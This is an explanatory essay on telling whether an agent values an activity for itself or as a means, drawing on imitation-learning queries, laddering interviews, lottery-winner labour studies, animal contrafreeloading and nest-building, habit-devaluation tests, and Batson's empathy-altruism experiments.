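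To find which features drive an expert's actions, de Haan and colleagues start with every possible subset of features. Three features give 8 subsets, and 14 give 16,384. They train one network to provide a candidate policy for each subset by hiding a random selection of features each time and telling the network which ones it can see. The learner then lets the candidates act, picks the situations in which they disagree most, and asks the expert what to do in them. In the driving example, it might ask about a pedestrian in the road while the brake light is off. If the expert brakes, the light is not the reason. The learner finally selects the subset whose policy best predicts the expert's answers.

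In two simulated tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and making a one-legged robot hop, the method identified the right features after a small number of queries. An older method that asks the expert about whatever situations the learner gets into needed hundreds of queries for the car and tens of thousands for the hopper for similar results. Expert queries did not work in three Atari games, where the learner did better by trying out candidate policies and comparing their scores. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreeing with an expert is an imperfect substitute for scoring well. The experts in all these tests were trained programs, so the results are weak evidence of how reliably people would answer.

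Even a perfect answer would not show whether something is valued for itself. A player who wants the key for itself and one who wants it for the treasure both respond to where the key is. The queries can only rule out candidates like the brake light.

Later researchers have looked for ways to ask the expert less. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) replaces the questions with changes to the starting state, and *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look while they act. Collecting more answers of the same type may not help. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which learners inferred rewards from people's preferences between pairs of runs. The learners still picked out the wrong features after many comparisons.

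In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023), the learner asks the user about a specific feature instead. Suppose a household robot crashes while fetching a glass mug. The user demonstrates the task once, and the learner searches for the smallest change to the scene that would have made the robot act as the user did. If the robot would have succeeded with a ceramic mug, the learner shows the user that run and asks whether the mug's material should matter. If the user says no, the learner retrains the robot on copies of the demonstration with mugs of every material.

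People need to see the altered run. In a pilot, five people tried to name the features behind a robot arm's failures without seeing an altered run, and none did better than chance. In the main experiment, 20 people worked through 12 tasks each and identified the right feature significantly more often once they had seen the altered run. When the altered feature was part of the goal, as when the robot had to go to the blue object and the learner showed it going to a red one, people correctly rejected the altered run 79% of the time. But the experimenters had given them these goals, and checking whether colour matters to a written instruction is easier than working out whether one gardens for the food.

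### Asking why

Market researchers use a method called laddering to find out what ends people's preferences serve. Reynolds and Gutman (1988) describe it in *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation*. An interviewer asks which of several products a person prefers, then keeps asking some version of "Why is that important to you?" One woman said she preferred flavoured crisps because of their strong taste. The strong taste made her eat less, eating less kept her from getting fat, and that gave her a better figure, which mattered for her self-esteem. Each answer is a means to the next, and self-esteem is the end.

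When people get stuck, the interviewer asks them to imagine doing without the thing. One man liked to drink a wine cooler, a mixture of wine and fruit juice, when he came home from work. Asked why a satisfying drink was important to him, he replied, "Because it is. I just enjoy it." The interviewer then asked what he would drink if he had no wine coolers. He said he would probably have a light beer, but he found it hard to stop drinking beer and then fell asleep before he could talk to his wife. The interviewer had asked him to imagine losing his usual option, as Rosa did when the council locked her garden, and his answer revealed a purpose he had not mentioned, which was to stay awake long enough to talk to his wife.

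But someone would also say "I just enjoy it" about an end. The interviewer treated it as an obstacle, and the written summary links the taste of the drink to good family life without mentioning enjoyment. The interviewee may well have valued the drink for itself and also preferred it to beer for his family's sake. Laddering is based on the assumption that every feature of a product matters because of some deeper value, so it tends to misclassify ends as means. A learner could correct for this by accepting "for no further reason" as an answer, and by asking whether he would still want the drink on an evening when he was sure to have his talk with his wife.

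Reynolds and Gutman allow 60 to 75 minutes for an interview. In that time, about three-quarters of people produce two or three ladders, and the rest produce no more than one. Language models can now conduct many such interviews at once, which makes it practical to question far more people. However, if a model suggests reasons during the interview, people may repeat them as their own answers.

### Would people work if they didn't need the money?

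Since a survey by Morse and Weiss in 1955, researchers have asked workers whether they would keep working if they had enough money to live on. Highhouse, Zickar and Yankelevich (2010), in *Would You Work If You Won the Lottery?*, followed the replies over time. About two-thirds of Americans consistently say they would, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Powerball numbers*. If a job is A and the pay is X, lottery winners get X without doing A, so researchers can compare these predictions with what winners do.

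For *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners* (2004), Arvey, Harpaz and Liao wrote to winners in Ohio and Iowa. They received 185 replies, a 16% response rate, and analysed 117. The average prize was $3.63 million. Of these 117 winners, 100 (85.5%) had kept working in some form, and 63% had stayed full time with the same employer.

The surveys can't show whether people are more attached to their work than they expect to be. The people who answered the hypothetical question were not the winners, and winners who had kept their jobs may have been more willing to fill in a form about work. The size of the prize also makes a large difference. The winners who carried on had received $2.59 million on average, which implies an average of nearly $10 million for the 17 who stopped. Arvey and colleagues also cite two earlier surveys by H. R. Kaplan. In one, nearly 80% of people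 who had won a million dollars gave up work, and in the other only 11% of winners did. The share of Americans who predict that they would stop, one-third, falls between these figures.

Arvey and colleagues also asked the winners how central work was to their lives. Those who rated it as more central were less likely to have stopped working, especially after a large prize. The ratings accounted for about 5% of the variation in who stopped, and their interaction with prize size for another 4%, while prize size accounted for 15%. The winners' answers were therefore informative, but less so than the size of the prize. Even this may overstate how well such answers predict behaviour, because the winners gave them after deciding whether to stop.

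Official records avoid the bias that arises when only some people reply to a survey. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, studied 200,937 Swedish lottery players aged 21 to 64. They compared people within groups where only chance determined the size of the prize, such as people with the same number of tickets in the same draw. A prize of about $140,000 reduced yearly earnings by 5.5% of the average. It also lowered the share of people in work by 2 percentage points and the working week by 1.3 hours. Earnings fell almost immediately and stayed lower for more than ten years. *Labor Supply Effects of Winning a Lottery* reports a similar pattern in the Netherlands, where winners cut their hours but seldom left work.

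American lottery winners reduce their earnings more than Swedish winners do. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, used tax records of people who won between 1999 and 2016. Every extra $100 of wealth reduced a household's yearly earnings by about $2.30, compared with about $1.30 in Sweden when the spouse's earnings are included. The American reduction was $1.30 in the poorest quarter of households and $3.10 in the richest. When Golosov and colleagues spread the winnings over the years in which people used them, each extra dollar of income reduced earnings by about 50 cents. They warn against using estimates from one country to predict behaviour in another.

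These reductions show that money was part of the reason for working, as we would expect. A yes-or-no question would miss them, because someone who drops one day a week after a win has "kept working", just as Rosa kept gardening when the probability fell from 98% to 73%.

The purpose of the remaining work is harder to determine because, in most cases, the free supply was too small. The Swedish prize of $140,000 was worth about six years of a typical person's disposable income, so a winner who cared only about money still had good reason to keep a job. The same problem arises when the neighbour brings Rosa five pumpkins and she wants ten.

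The bus driver's $20 million was surely enough money, but a job provides more than pay. Arvey and colleagues distinguish extrinsic reasons for working, such as financial security, from intrinsic ones, such as identity, self-esteem and status. Someone who works for status is still using the job as a means, even though psychologists call the reason intrinsic. To find out whether such a person values the work itself, an experimenter would have to provide the status as well as the money, perhaps through an impressive title with no duties. Unlike a lottery, which changes only the money, an experiment can also assign the work, as one did in a refugee camp.

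Stopping is also ambiguous, because a winner may have enjoyed the job and still left it for something better that they couldn't afford before. About 10% of the winners in Ohio and Iowa started their own businesses.

### Why answers and behaviour differ

Economists call the difference between hypothetical and real choices hypothetical bias. One cause is that people don't have to live with a hypothetical choice. The error can go in either direction, because a worker can say she would keep her job without having to get up on Monday morning, or say she would resign without having to fill the empty days.

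People may also not know what they would do. Most workers have never had enough money to stop working, and Rosa has never had a winter of free meals. People may need to experience a change before they know what they want under it, as the rats Burton and Balleine describe did. Reynolds and Gutman found that people often had no ready answer when asked why a product mattered to them, and some had bought it out of habit. An interviewer who presses for a reason may get one the person has only just thought of.

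Even people who know their reasons may prefer not to give them. They may say they would go on working because it sounds industrious, or that they garden for love because it sounds better than admitting they can't afford vegetables. When questions became too personal, the people in the laddering interviews fell silent, changed the subject or said they didn't know. One remedy is to ask about somebody else. One man said he drank wine coolers at parties just because his friends had them, but he willingly explained that his friends served them to impress people. The interviewer could still only guess whether that explanation also applied to him.

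These errors tend to repeat, which limits how much a learner can gain by asking again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of people who garden for its own sake say they would continue if food were free, and that 40% of those who garden for food say so too. If the learner starts with even odds and Rosa says yes, the odds that she gardens for its own sake become 0.9/0.4, or 2.25 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.69. Asking her twice more will probably produce the same answer and leave the probability near 0.69. Three days of gardening with the canteen open raised it to 0.97, because each day was a separate choice. A different type of query, such as a game or a comparison between two imaginary days, would help more than repeating the question if its errors have different causes.

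### When a question is the better instrument

Some changes are too dangerous to make. De Haan and colleagues point out that a learner can't put a human driver into a hazardous situation to see what the driver does, but it can describe the situation or show a picture of it. Other changes are impossible, such as giving Alice ice cream that is as healthy as vegetables, but she can still say what she would choose. The learner can also easily guarantee several outcomes at once in a question. It could ask the man who took a job for two reasons what he would do if he were sure of both the money and impressing his girlfriend.

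A real change can also create new motives, as when Rosa gardens harder because her neighbour's deliveries humiliate her. Asking her about free pumpkins is less likely to insult her.

Asking is especially useful for discovering ends the learner has not thought of, which Kenton and colleagues' procedure cannot reveal. A learner who had only watched the man with the wine cooler would probably not have thought of his conversations with his wife. Once he mentioned them, the learner could arrange some evenings on which he had already talked with her, then see what he drank.

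Questions can also help the learner interpret a change it has already made. If Rosa keeps gardening after the canteen opens, the learner can ask her how long she thinks the canteen will stay open. People often find it easier to say what they expect than why they want something, and Rosa has less reason to flatter herself when she predicts how long the canteen will last than when she explains why she gardens.

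## What have such tests found in animals?

Animals can't explain why they do something, so researchers have had to change their circumstances and watch what they do. They have put free food next to food that takes work, given animals finished nests just before they would have built their own, and spoiled food that an animal had learnt to work for. Animals often carry on anyway. According to the predictions for Rosa's garden, this would mean they value the activity for itself, but researchers also found reasons for carrying on that those predictions left out.

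### Working for food that is free

In 1963 the psychologist Glen Jensen gave about 200 rats a choice between food in a bowl and food they got by stepping on a pedal. Many used the pedal even though the food in the bowl was free. Researchers call this contrafreeloading and have since reported it in other animals, including pigeons, pigs, giraffes and grizzly bears. Inglis, Forkmann and Lazarus reviewed the evidence in *Free food or earned food?* (1997) and concluded that animals of many species prefer to work for their food unless they are quite hungry.

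Some researchers count any work for food as contrafreeloading if free food is available. Others require the animal to earn at least half of what it eats, which is much stronger evidence that it wants to work. The dogs in *Domestic pet dogs do not show a preference to contrafreeload* were willing to work for food but did not prefer this to eating free food.

Cats are reputed to be the only species that will not work for food when the same food is freely available. The evidence used to be a study of six laboratory cats kept at 85–90% of their normal weight, which may have been too hungry to work for food they could get without effort. Delgado, Han and Bain (2021), in *Domestic cats prefer freely available food over food that requires effort*, therefore tested normally fed pets in their own homes. In each of ten half-hour trials, a cat was given equal amounts of its usual dry food on a tray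 and in a puzzle of the same size, from which it had to scoop the food with its paws. None of the 17 cats that completed the study ate more from the puzzle than from the tray. Eight hardly used the puzzle, and two of those ate nothing from it. Three other cats had refused the puzzle during training and left the study, so the full group was probably even less willing to use it.

Delgado and colleagues classed four cats as willing to contrafreeload, but even these may only have wanted a full meal. The tray held only half of each meal, so a cat that wanted all of it had to use the puzzle, just as Rosa had to garden when she wanted ten pumpkins and her neighbour brought five. All four cats ate most of the food in both places. Benedict, a ten-year-old, ate 83 grams from each and spent 87% of his time at the puzzle, but he never started a meal there. He probably finished the tray and then worked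 for the rest.

Benedict's figures also show why time is a poor measure of preference. Food in a puzzle takes longer to eat, so an animal can spend most of its time there without liking the work. The best-known result with grizzly bears is that they spent longer with closed food boxes than with free food, but that may also be because the boxed food took longer to eat.

### Working for information

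An animal that gets food by pressing a lever also learns whether the lever still works. Inglis and colleagues argue that animals work at the currently worse food source to keep track of it, because it may unexpectedly become the better one.

Invented numbers show when this would be worthwhile. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the bowl will be empty tomorrow. If it is, an animal that knows the lever works will go straight to it, while one that doesn't know will lose 40 units searching. Checking the lever today is then worth 0.05 × 40 = 2 units. If a press takes 1 unit of effort, the animal should press, even if it gets no pleasure from pressing and has a full bowl beside it. If it is very hungry, the delay before eating may lose it more than 2 units, in which case it should go to the bowl.

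This explanation fits the finding that animals contrafreeload less when they are hungry or have to work harder. But boredom would also explain much of this evidence. Animals contrafreeload more when their surroundings give them little to see or hear, as we would expect if they wanted something to do, and hungry animals may be less interested in play.

A better test makes both the food and information about it freely available. *Working for food is related to range use in free-range broiler chickens* describes an experiment in which Mongolian gerbils chose the harder-to-reach source when the food was hidden, but the easier one when they could see the food in both places. If the gerbils had enjoyed the effort itself, seeing the food should have made little difference to their choice.

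The gerbils' choice also counts against competence theory, the idea that animals work because they like to control their surroundings and find success at a task rewarding in itself. Under this theory, success at reaching visible food should be as rewarding as success at reaching hidden food. However, *Goats work for food in a contrafreeloading task* points out that an animal could have both motives, and that the balance may differ between species.

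The cats' behaviour doesn't help us choose between these explanations. Their puzzle had a translucent cover and some compartments faced upwards, so they could see much of the food. They had also practised with it for days, which left them little to learn from it. A cat would therefore have gone to the tray whether it cared only about information or only about food.

Animals may value checking on food sources for itself, even if contrafreeloading is useful because it lets them check. Inglis and colleagues explain why natural selection would favour animals that check, but a rat pressing a lever need not be thinking about future meals. It may just enjoy exploring, because rats that enjoyed exploring left more offspring. To find out, an experimenter would have to offer information that could never help the animal get anything, as psychologists have done in studies of human curiosity.

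### Supplying the finished nest

A hen about to lay normally builds a nest first. Hughes, Duncan and Brown (1989), in *The performance of nest building by domestic hens*, offered hens a flat surface of litter, a complete hollow nest, or a complete nest with an egg in it. A hen that builds only to have a nest should build less when she already has one.

The hens did at least as much nest-building in the finished nests as on the flat litter. In the finished nests they more often gathered litter towards themselves with their beaks, and more often picked up pieces and dropped them over their shoulders. They crouched, turned and scraped with their feet equally often in all three conditions. Hughes and colleagues concluded that nest-building can be rewarding in itself, and that a farmer who supplies a nest must also give the hen a chance to build.

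It is odd, though, that some of the building increased, because a hen that simply enjoys gathering litter should enjoy it about as much on a flat surface. A finished nest may trigger the movements, perhaps because a hen sitting in a hollow has a rim of litter within reach of her beak. Birds do have triggered behaviours like this. According to *The role of cognition in nesting*, some parent birds will retrieve an object near the nest that is not an egg if it looks enough like one, and we would not conclude from this that they value the object.

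Sows gave a more mixed result. In *The preparturient behaviour of sows in enriched pens* (Arey, Petchey and Fowler, 1991), six sows dug hollows in sand and lined them with straw from dispensers in the day before they gave birth. Another six received a finished nest the day before giving birth. These sows took less straw, so the finished nest replaced some of their work. But they carried and pawed at straw as much as the others, rooted with their snouts more, and spent longer on nest-building.

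A later review by Arey (1997), *Behavioural observations of peri-parturient sows and the development of alternative farrowing accommodation*, suggests why only part of the behaviour responded. Hormones largely trigger the first phase, in which the sow prepares the site. The second phase, in which she gathers and arranges material, depends more on feedback from the nest. Sows without nesting material go through only the first phase, rooting and pawing at the floor.

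*Welfare of pigs on farm* calls this behaviour "intrinsically motivated", meaning that it needs no cue from the surroundings. The phrase can mislead, because a behaviour that starts from within is not necessarily one the animal values for itself. Hormones might make a sow want to root, or they might make her root as involuntarily as she shivers. An article in Canadian Poultry Magazine treats cause and value separately, explaining that preventing a behaviour is more likely to harm a hen if its causes are mainly internal and if performing it matters to her apart from its results.

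### Making the animal pay

Animal-welfare researchers try to tell whether an animal wants something or is only responding to a trigger by making the animal work for access. Litter under a hen's beak may trigger gathering, but it cannot easily explain why she would push open a heavy door to reach a nest in the next pen, since pushing doors is not part of nest-building. Researchers can also compare how hard she pushes for a nest with how hard she pushes for food.

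Cooper and Appleby (2003), in *The Value of Environmental Resources to Domestic Hens*, taught 12 hens to push a locked door that opened once they had done enough work. The door led either to a nest box or, after the hens had spent some hours away, back to their home pen, which had food, water, litter and a perch. Cooper and Appleby found that hens worked about as hard for the nest 40 minutes before laying as they did to get home after four hours away, and worked even harder for the nest 20 minutes before laying.

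Tests that made sows work for straw gave conflicting results. In an experiment by Hutson that Arey reviews, sows had to lift a lever ten times for 2 kilograms of straw, and they lifted it no more often for straw than for an empty box. Arey's own sows pressed a panel to enter a pen that held 18 kilograms of straw. As the number of presses required rose, they cut back on straw and food at a similar rate, and as birth approached they pressed more for straw but not for food. Portion size may explain part of the disagreement. Sows with free access to straw take about 23 kilograms, so Hutson's sows would have had to earn about a dozen portions to build a normal nest.

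A hen that works to enter a nest box wants something inside, but it could be the nest or the chance to build one. Duncan and Kite (1989), in *Nest site selection and nest-building behaviour in domestic fowl*, offered hens choices that separated some of the possibilities. Hens preferred a nest they could mould only with their bodies and feet to one they could work only with their beaks. They would use an already moulded nest as long as they could still make the moulding movements. But when Duncan and Kite offered such nests beside ordinary litter, most hens chose the litter. This is better evidence that hens want to build than their movements in a finished nest are, because each hen was choosing where to go, though the hens may also have found litter more comfortable.

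A similar choice test suggests that sows want a good nest as well as the chance to make one. Arey and colleagues gave sows several ready-made nests, each with one useful feature such as a hollow or a mattress, along with a plain area containing loose straw. When the plain area had at least 4.5 kilograms of straw, every sow gave birth there. When it had only 2.25 kilograms, some sows carried the straw to a ready-made nest, improved the nest with it and gave birth there. A sow that cared only about handling straw would have had no reason to use it to improve a nest.

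### Pressing for food the rat no longer wants

A hen that has pushed the same door hundreds of times may push it whether or not she wants what is behind it. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson developed a test for this that psychologists still use. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) describe the usual procedure in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then move the rats away from the lever and make the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by giving them a drug that makes them feel sick after eating some. Finally, the rats return to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

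Psychologists call this last stage an extinction test, and it must be run without pellets. If the lever still produced them, a rat that pressed purely out of habit would get a pellet, find it disgusting and press less, and the experimenters might wrongly conclude that it had been pressing for the food. When no pellets arrive, the rat can take account of their new value only by remembering that the lever used to produce them. Any rat will press less as it discovers that nothing comes out, so the experimenters compare its pressing with pressing for food that is still attractive.

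After moderate training, rats press less for the spoiled food, which shows that they had been pressing to get it. But Adams reported in 1982 that rats with much more training kept pressing. Later experiments repeated this result many times, according to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*.

The standard explanation is that rats can learn to press a lever in two ways. A rat may learn that pressing produces pellets, and press because it wants one. Each pellet also strengthens a direct link between being in the box and pressing the lever. The pellet is not part of this link, so spoiling the pellets afterwards leaves the link as strong as before. With enough practice, the link alone can keep the rat pressing. An AI system can persist in a similar way after its training has finished, because its policy no longer changes.

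If habit adds h to Rosa's reason to garden, her total reason on an ordinary day becomes a + x + g + h. Opening the canteen removes g. Suppose that she doesn't care about having pumpkins and that her enjoyment of gardening only just makes up for the effort, so x and a are both 0. If years of practice have made h equal to 2, she will garden on 88% of days with the canteen open, the same as if she enjoyed gardening and had no habit. Observing her on more free-food days would never let us tell these two explanations apart.

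The learner also can't tell from the amount of practice alone whether a habit has formed. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol over at least 100 sessions still pressed less when they had just had some. With more training, this drop became smaller in some rats but larger in others.

### Looking for the same habits in people

Habits have proved harder to train in people than in rats. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues had 31 people press keys to earn two kinds of snack, some for one day and others for three, and then let them eat as much as they wanted of one snack. Those who had practised for three days kept pressing for the snack they were full of, while those who had practised for one day pressed less for it.

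De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce such an effect and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students they had done so. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the other wrist. Students who had practised 33 times with each signal did not adjust significantly less than those who had practised twice. Two other attempts closely copied the snack experiment. The people who trained for three days averaged about 8,600 presses in one and 11,400 in the other, but they turned away from the unwanted snack as readily as those who had made about 2,000.

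Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, changed the test so that a response that had earned a reward now prevented the reward. This did not reveal habits either.

Two later teams, led by Pool and by Gera, also found that extra training made no difference to the snack task. But even after a single day of training, most of their participants kept pressing for the snack they had just filled up on. Both teams concluded that one day was enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it right away, so they could have been saving some for later. They could also have been pressing out of boredom.

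To remove these motives, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money instead of food and then made one of the two outcomes cost money. Of 107 participants, 71 adjusted strongly, and most of the other 36 adjusted to some extent. Adjusting was more common after three days of training (40 of 52 people) than after one (31 of 55), the opposite of what we would expect if training had built a habit. The people who adjusted least also tended to rate the outcome they should have been avoiding more highly. Pool's and Gera's data showed a similar pattern. The correlations were modest, between 0.20 and 0.32, so a failure to spoil the reward probably explains only some of the persistence. Still, a learner that attributes all unexplained persistence to habit may overlook an end that the person is still pursuing.

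People do show habits when they have to hurry. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people practised four responses, either in one session or over four days. The experimenters then switched two of the responses. People with more practice made the old responses more often, but only when they had very little time to prepare. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, extra practice affected responses made within about a second, and the effect had largely disappeared after two and a half seconds.

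Rosa has all morning to decide whether to garden, so she should be able to overrule a habit if she has a reason to. But she may have gardened for twenty years, and *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* points out that everyday habits form over weeks or months in familiar places, while most laboratory training is brief and concentrated. The laboratory failures therefore don't show that a habit as old as Rosa's would be weak.

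### Ruling out habit

Before deciding that Rosa gardens out of habit or for enjoyment, the learner should check that the change has worked on her. If the canteen's food disgusts her, she still has a reason to grow her own. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues recommend checking each person separately, because a group's average rating of the reward can fall sharply while some members still want it as much as before.

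The learner can then make further changes that should affect a habit and an enjoyed activity differently:

| Further change while food is free | Rosa gardens out of habit | Rosa enjoys gardening |
|---|---|---|
| The canteen stays open for years | Gardens less as the habit fades | Continues |
| She moves to a house with an unfamiliar garden | Gardens much less | Continues once she has settled in |
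| The council locks her garden | Does not look for another | Looks for another plot |
| She has as much gardening as she wants elsewhere | Continues in her own garden | Gardens less for a while |

The unfamiliar garden is weak evidence by itself, because Rosa might enjoy gardening only among plants she knows. The locked garden is more informative. A habit links a familiar place to a familiar action, so it might take her to the gate in the morning, but it would not lead her to call the council about a plot across town. For the same reason, hens' first pushes on a newly installed door are informative, but by the five-hundredth push they may be acting out of habit.

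The last change in the table applies the rats' test to the activity instead of the food. Suppose Rosa spends a weekend digging in a friend's garden until she has had enough. If her enjoyment was worth 2 and the weekend has temporarily used it up, the probability that she gardens on Monday falls from 88% to 50%. If she was gardening out of habit, the probability should stay near 88%. She might skip Monday because her back hurts, so the learner should compare that Monday with one after an equally tiring weekend of walking.

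## What have such tests found in people?

People can explain why they do things, but In-Mind's *Altruism* warns that those who help others often do not know their real purpose or will not admit it. Psychologists have therefore also changed people's circumstances. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, point out that we all reason this way in daily life. In their example, music-loving Suzie is unusually attentive one morning to her well-off colleague Frank, who wonders whether she likes him or just wants him to take her to a concert. At lunchtime she receives two tickets from her father. She no longer needs Frank to get to the concert, and she walks coolly past him to invite John.

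### Leaving instead of helping

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave alms to a beggar and said that relieving the man's distress also relieved his own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* cite John Aubrey's seventeenth-century *Brief Lives* for the story. If helping is A and the other person's relief is X, Hobbes was treating X as a means to his own comfort, G. Egoists believe that the end is always some benefit to oneself. Their opponents believe that people are sometimes altruistic, meaning that they can value another person's welfare as an end.

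People help more when they feel empathy, which in this research means sympathy, compassion or tenderness towards someone in need. The psychologist Daniel Batson has spent about four decades trying to find out what such people ultimately want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes an early experiment from *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (Batson, Duncan and colleagues, 1981). Students watched another student, Elaine, appear to receive electric shocks at random moments while she worked on a task. They thought the broadcast was live, but it was a recording and Elaine was acting. She said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked each student to take her place.

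Some students had learned beforehand that Elaine's values and interests were very like their own, which made them feel more empathy, and others that hers were very different. The experimenters told some students that they could go home if they refused, and others that they would have to watch eight more rounds. Leaving would end the unpleasant sight as surely as helping would, but it would do nothing for Elaine. These are the shares who agreed to take the shocks:

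| | Free to leave | Must keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine very different (less empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine very similar (more empathy) | 91% | 82% |

The students with less empathy behaved as Hobbes's explanation predicts. So many of them left when they could that leaving must have been attractive, which shows that the change worked. The students with more empathy helped whether or not they could leave.

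Each of the four groups had only 11 students, so the experiment could have missed a weaker selfish motive. If 70% of all high-empathy students would have helped when free to leave, a group of 11 would still have included ten or more helpers about 11% of the time. But several more experiments gave the same pattern, except for one in which the experimenters described the shocks as clearly painful. In that experiment, even students with strong empathy tended to leave if they could. This is compatible with altruism, since someone can care about Elaine but care more about avoiding severe pain.

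A better objection is that leaving the room does not stop people thinking about what they saw. Someone who walked away from their own mother in distress would expect to go on feeling terrible. If the students expected this too, leaving gave them only part of the relief they wanted, much as five free pumpkins gave Rosa only half of what she needed. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by also varying how easily people expected to forget the victim. People who felt more empathy still helped more, even when they expected to forget easily.

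### A separate change for each selfish purpose

Being free to leave spares people an unpleasant sight, but it does not bring them praise, a clear conscience or a better mood. Any of these could be the real end of helping, so Batson and others needed a different change for each:

| Possible selfish purpose | Change that tests it |
|---|---|
| To stop watching someone suffer | People may leave |
| To avoid disapproval | Nobody will know that they refused |
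| To avoid guilt | They have a good excuse for refusing |
| To earn praise or feel proud | The problem goes away without their help |
| To cheer themselves up | Their mood will improve anyway, or cannot improve |
| To share the other person's joy | They will not hear how things turned out |

Fultz, Batson and colleagues (1986) gave students notes from a lonely newcomer, Janet, and then a chance to spend time with her. One version of the study kept the students' choices secret to remove the fear of disapproval. Each student in it believed that no one else would read the notes, replied in a sealed envelope, and knew that Janet would not hear about a refusal. Students told to imagine Janet's feelings still offered more help than those told to read the notes objectively.

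Guilt is harder to remove because people bring their consciences with them. One experiment that Batson and Shaw review gave people an excuse not to help by showing them that only two of the seven people asked earlier had agreed. In another, volunteers had to pass a qualifying test before they could take electric shocks in someone else's place, and some were told that most people failed it. A volunteer who only wanted to avoid blame could easily offer to help and then do badly on purpose. When they thought the test was hard, people with little empathy did worse, while people with strong empathy did better. A wish to look or feel blameless can't easily explain why the strongly empathic volunteers did better, because they could have satisfied that wish by failing, without taking any shocks.

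To test for pride, the experimenters led people to expect that they could save someone from shocks without harm to themselves, then told some of them that the threat had disappeared by chance. The other person was therefore safe without their help, which should disappoint anyone who wanted to be the rescuer. But people with strong empathy felt better whenever the other person escaped the shocks, whether or not they had helped.

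The dispute over mood has been harder to settle. In *Empathy-based helping*, Cialdini, Schaller and colleagues (1987) suggested that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. The researchers gave some people a placebo and told them it would keep their mood from changing for a while, so they would not expect helping to make them feel better. These people were unhelpful even when they felt strong empathy, as we would expect if their goal was to improve their mood. Batson and Shaw object that the procedure also distracted people, which may itself have reduced helping.

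Experimenters prefer to promise people a pleasant experience whether or not they help, which supplies the better mood directly instead of breaking its link to helping. Schaller and Cialdini tried this in 1988 and claimed support for the view that people help to improve their own mood, but they admitted that their evidence was weak. In two experiments by Batson and colleagues in 1989, people with strong empathy still helped when they expected their mood to improve anyway. However, if the promised experience seemed too small to cure their sadness, they still had a selfish reason to help.

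A person might also help in order to enjoy the other's relief. Most of the earlier changes would not remove this motive, because the joy depends on the victim recovering and not on who helps. In *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis*, Batson and colleagues (1991) told people that a needy person had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of improving substantially, then let them choose between hearing from that person again and hearing from someone else. People looking for joy should have become keener to hear from the person as the chance rose. Those with strong empathy wanted to hear from the person more than others did, but the stated chance of improvement made no clear difference to them.

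### What the helping experiments leave open

Removing one purpose at a time can hide a real reason, as it did with the man who took a job for both the money and his girlfriend's admiration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that helping Elaine spares a student 3 units of distress and 3 of guilt, and that the shocks cause 2 units of pain. The advantage of helping is 4, which gives a 98% probability of helping under the logistic rule used for Rosa. If the student can escape the distress by leaving, the advantage falls to 1 and the probability to 73%. If the student also has an excuse that removes the guilt, they fall to −2 and 12%. A small experiment that removed only the distress could easily miss the drop to 73%, and the student would look like an altruist even though both purposes were selfish.

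Batson thinks no combination of the known selfish explanations can fit all the results. Most of the students who felt little empathy for Elaine left when they could, so ordinary guilt was not enough to make them stay. This gives Batson some support, because a selfish combination would then have to consist of motives that grow with empathy. Neuberg, Cialdini and colleagues, in *Does Empathy Lead to Anything More Than Superficial Helping?*, ask researchers to measure the plausible alternatives and check whether empathy still predicts helping after controlling for all of them together.

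Some alternative explanations are hard to rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that sealed envelopes cannot hide a refusal from an all-knowing God, so people who fear divine punishment would have helped Janet in secret too. Others may help because they want to follow a moral principle or a social norm, in which case they are not egoists but still do not value Janet's welfare for itself.

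Cialdini and colleagues proposed another explanation in 1997, that people help when they feel "oneness" with someone. They measured it by asking people to choose between pairs of overlapping circles and to rate how much they would use the word "we". These answers are weak evidence that anyone confuses Janet's interests with their own, since friends who say "we" still know which of them is lonely. Batson's group reported that empathy again predicted helping once they corrected problems in the method.

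In *Altruism*, Stich, Doris and Preston-Roedder (2010) judged that this research had made "illuminating progress" but had not resolved the debate, which seems fair. McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) confirmed in a study of 680 people that empathy increases helping. This removes one worry about the small early samples, but a larger sample cannot show what the helpers want. The case for altruism rests on the experiments that changed the helpers' situation. Their results make wanting to stop watching someone suffer and fearing other people's disapproval poor explanations of what high-empathy helpers did.

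### Activities after the rewards end

An experimenter who wants to know whether someone enjoys an activity can pay them for it and then stop paying. In *Effects of Externally Mediated Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*, Edward Deci (1971) had 24 students assemble shapes from puzzle blocks in three sessions. In the middle session, half the students earned a dollar for each puzzle they solved. During every session the experimenter left the room for eight minutes, and the students could carry on with the puzzle, read magazines or do nothing. Psychologists call this a free-choice test. Students earned nothing for puzzles they solved during this time, so a student who wanted only money had no reason to continue.

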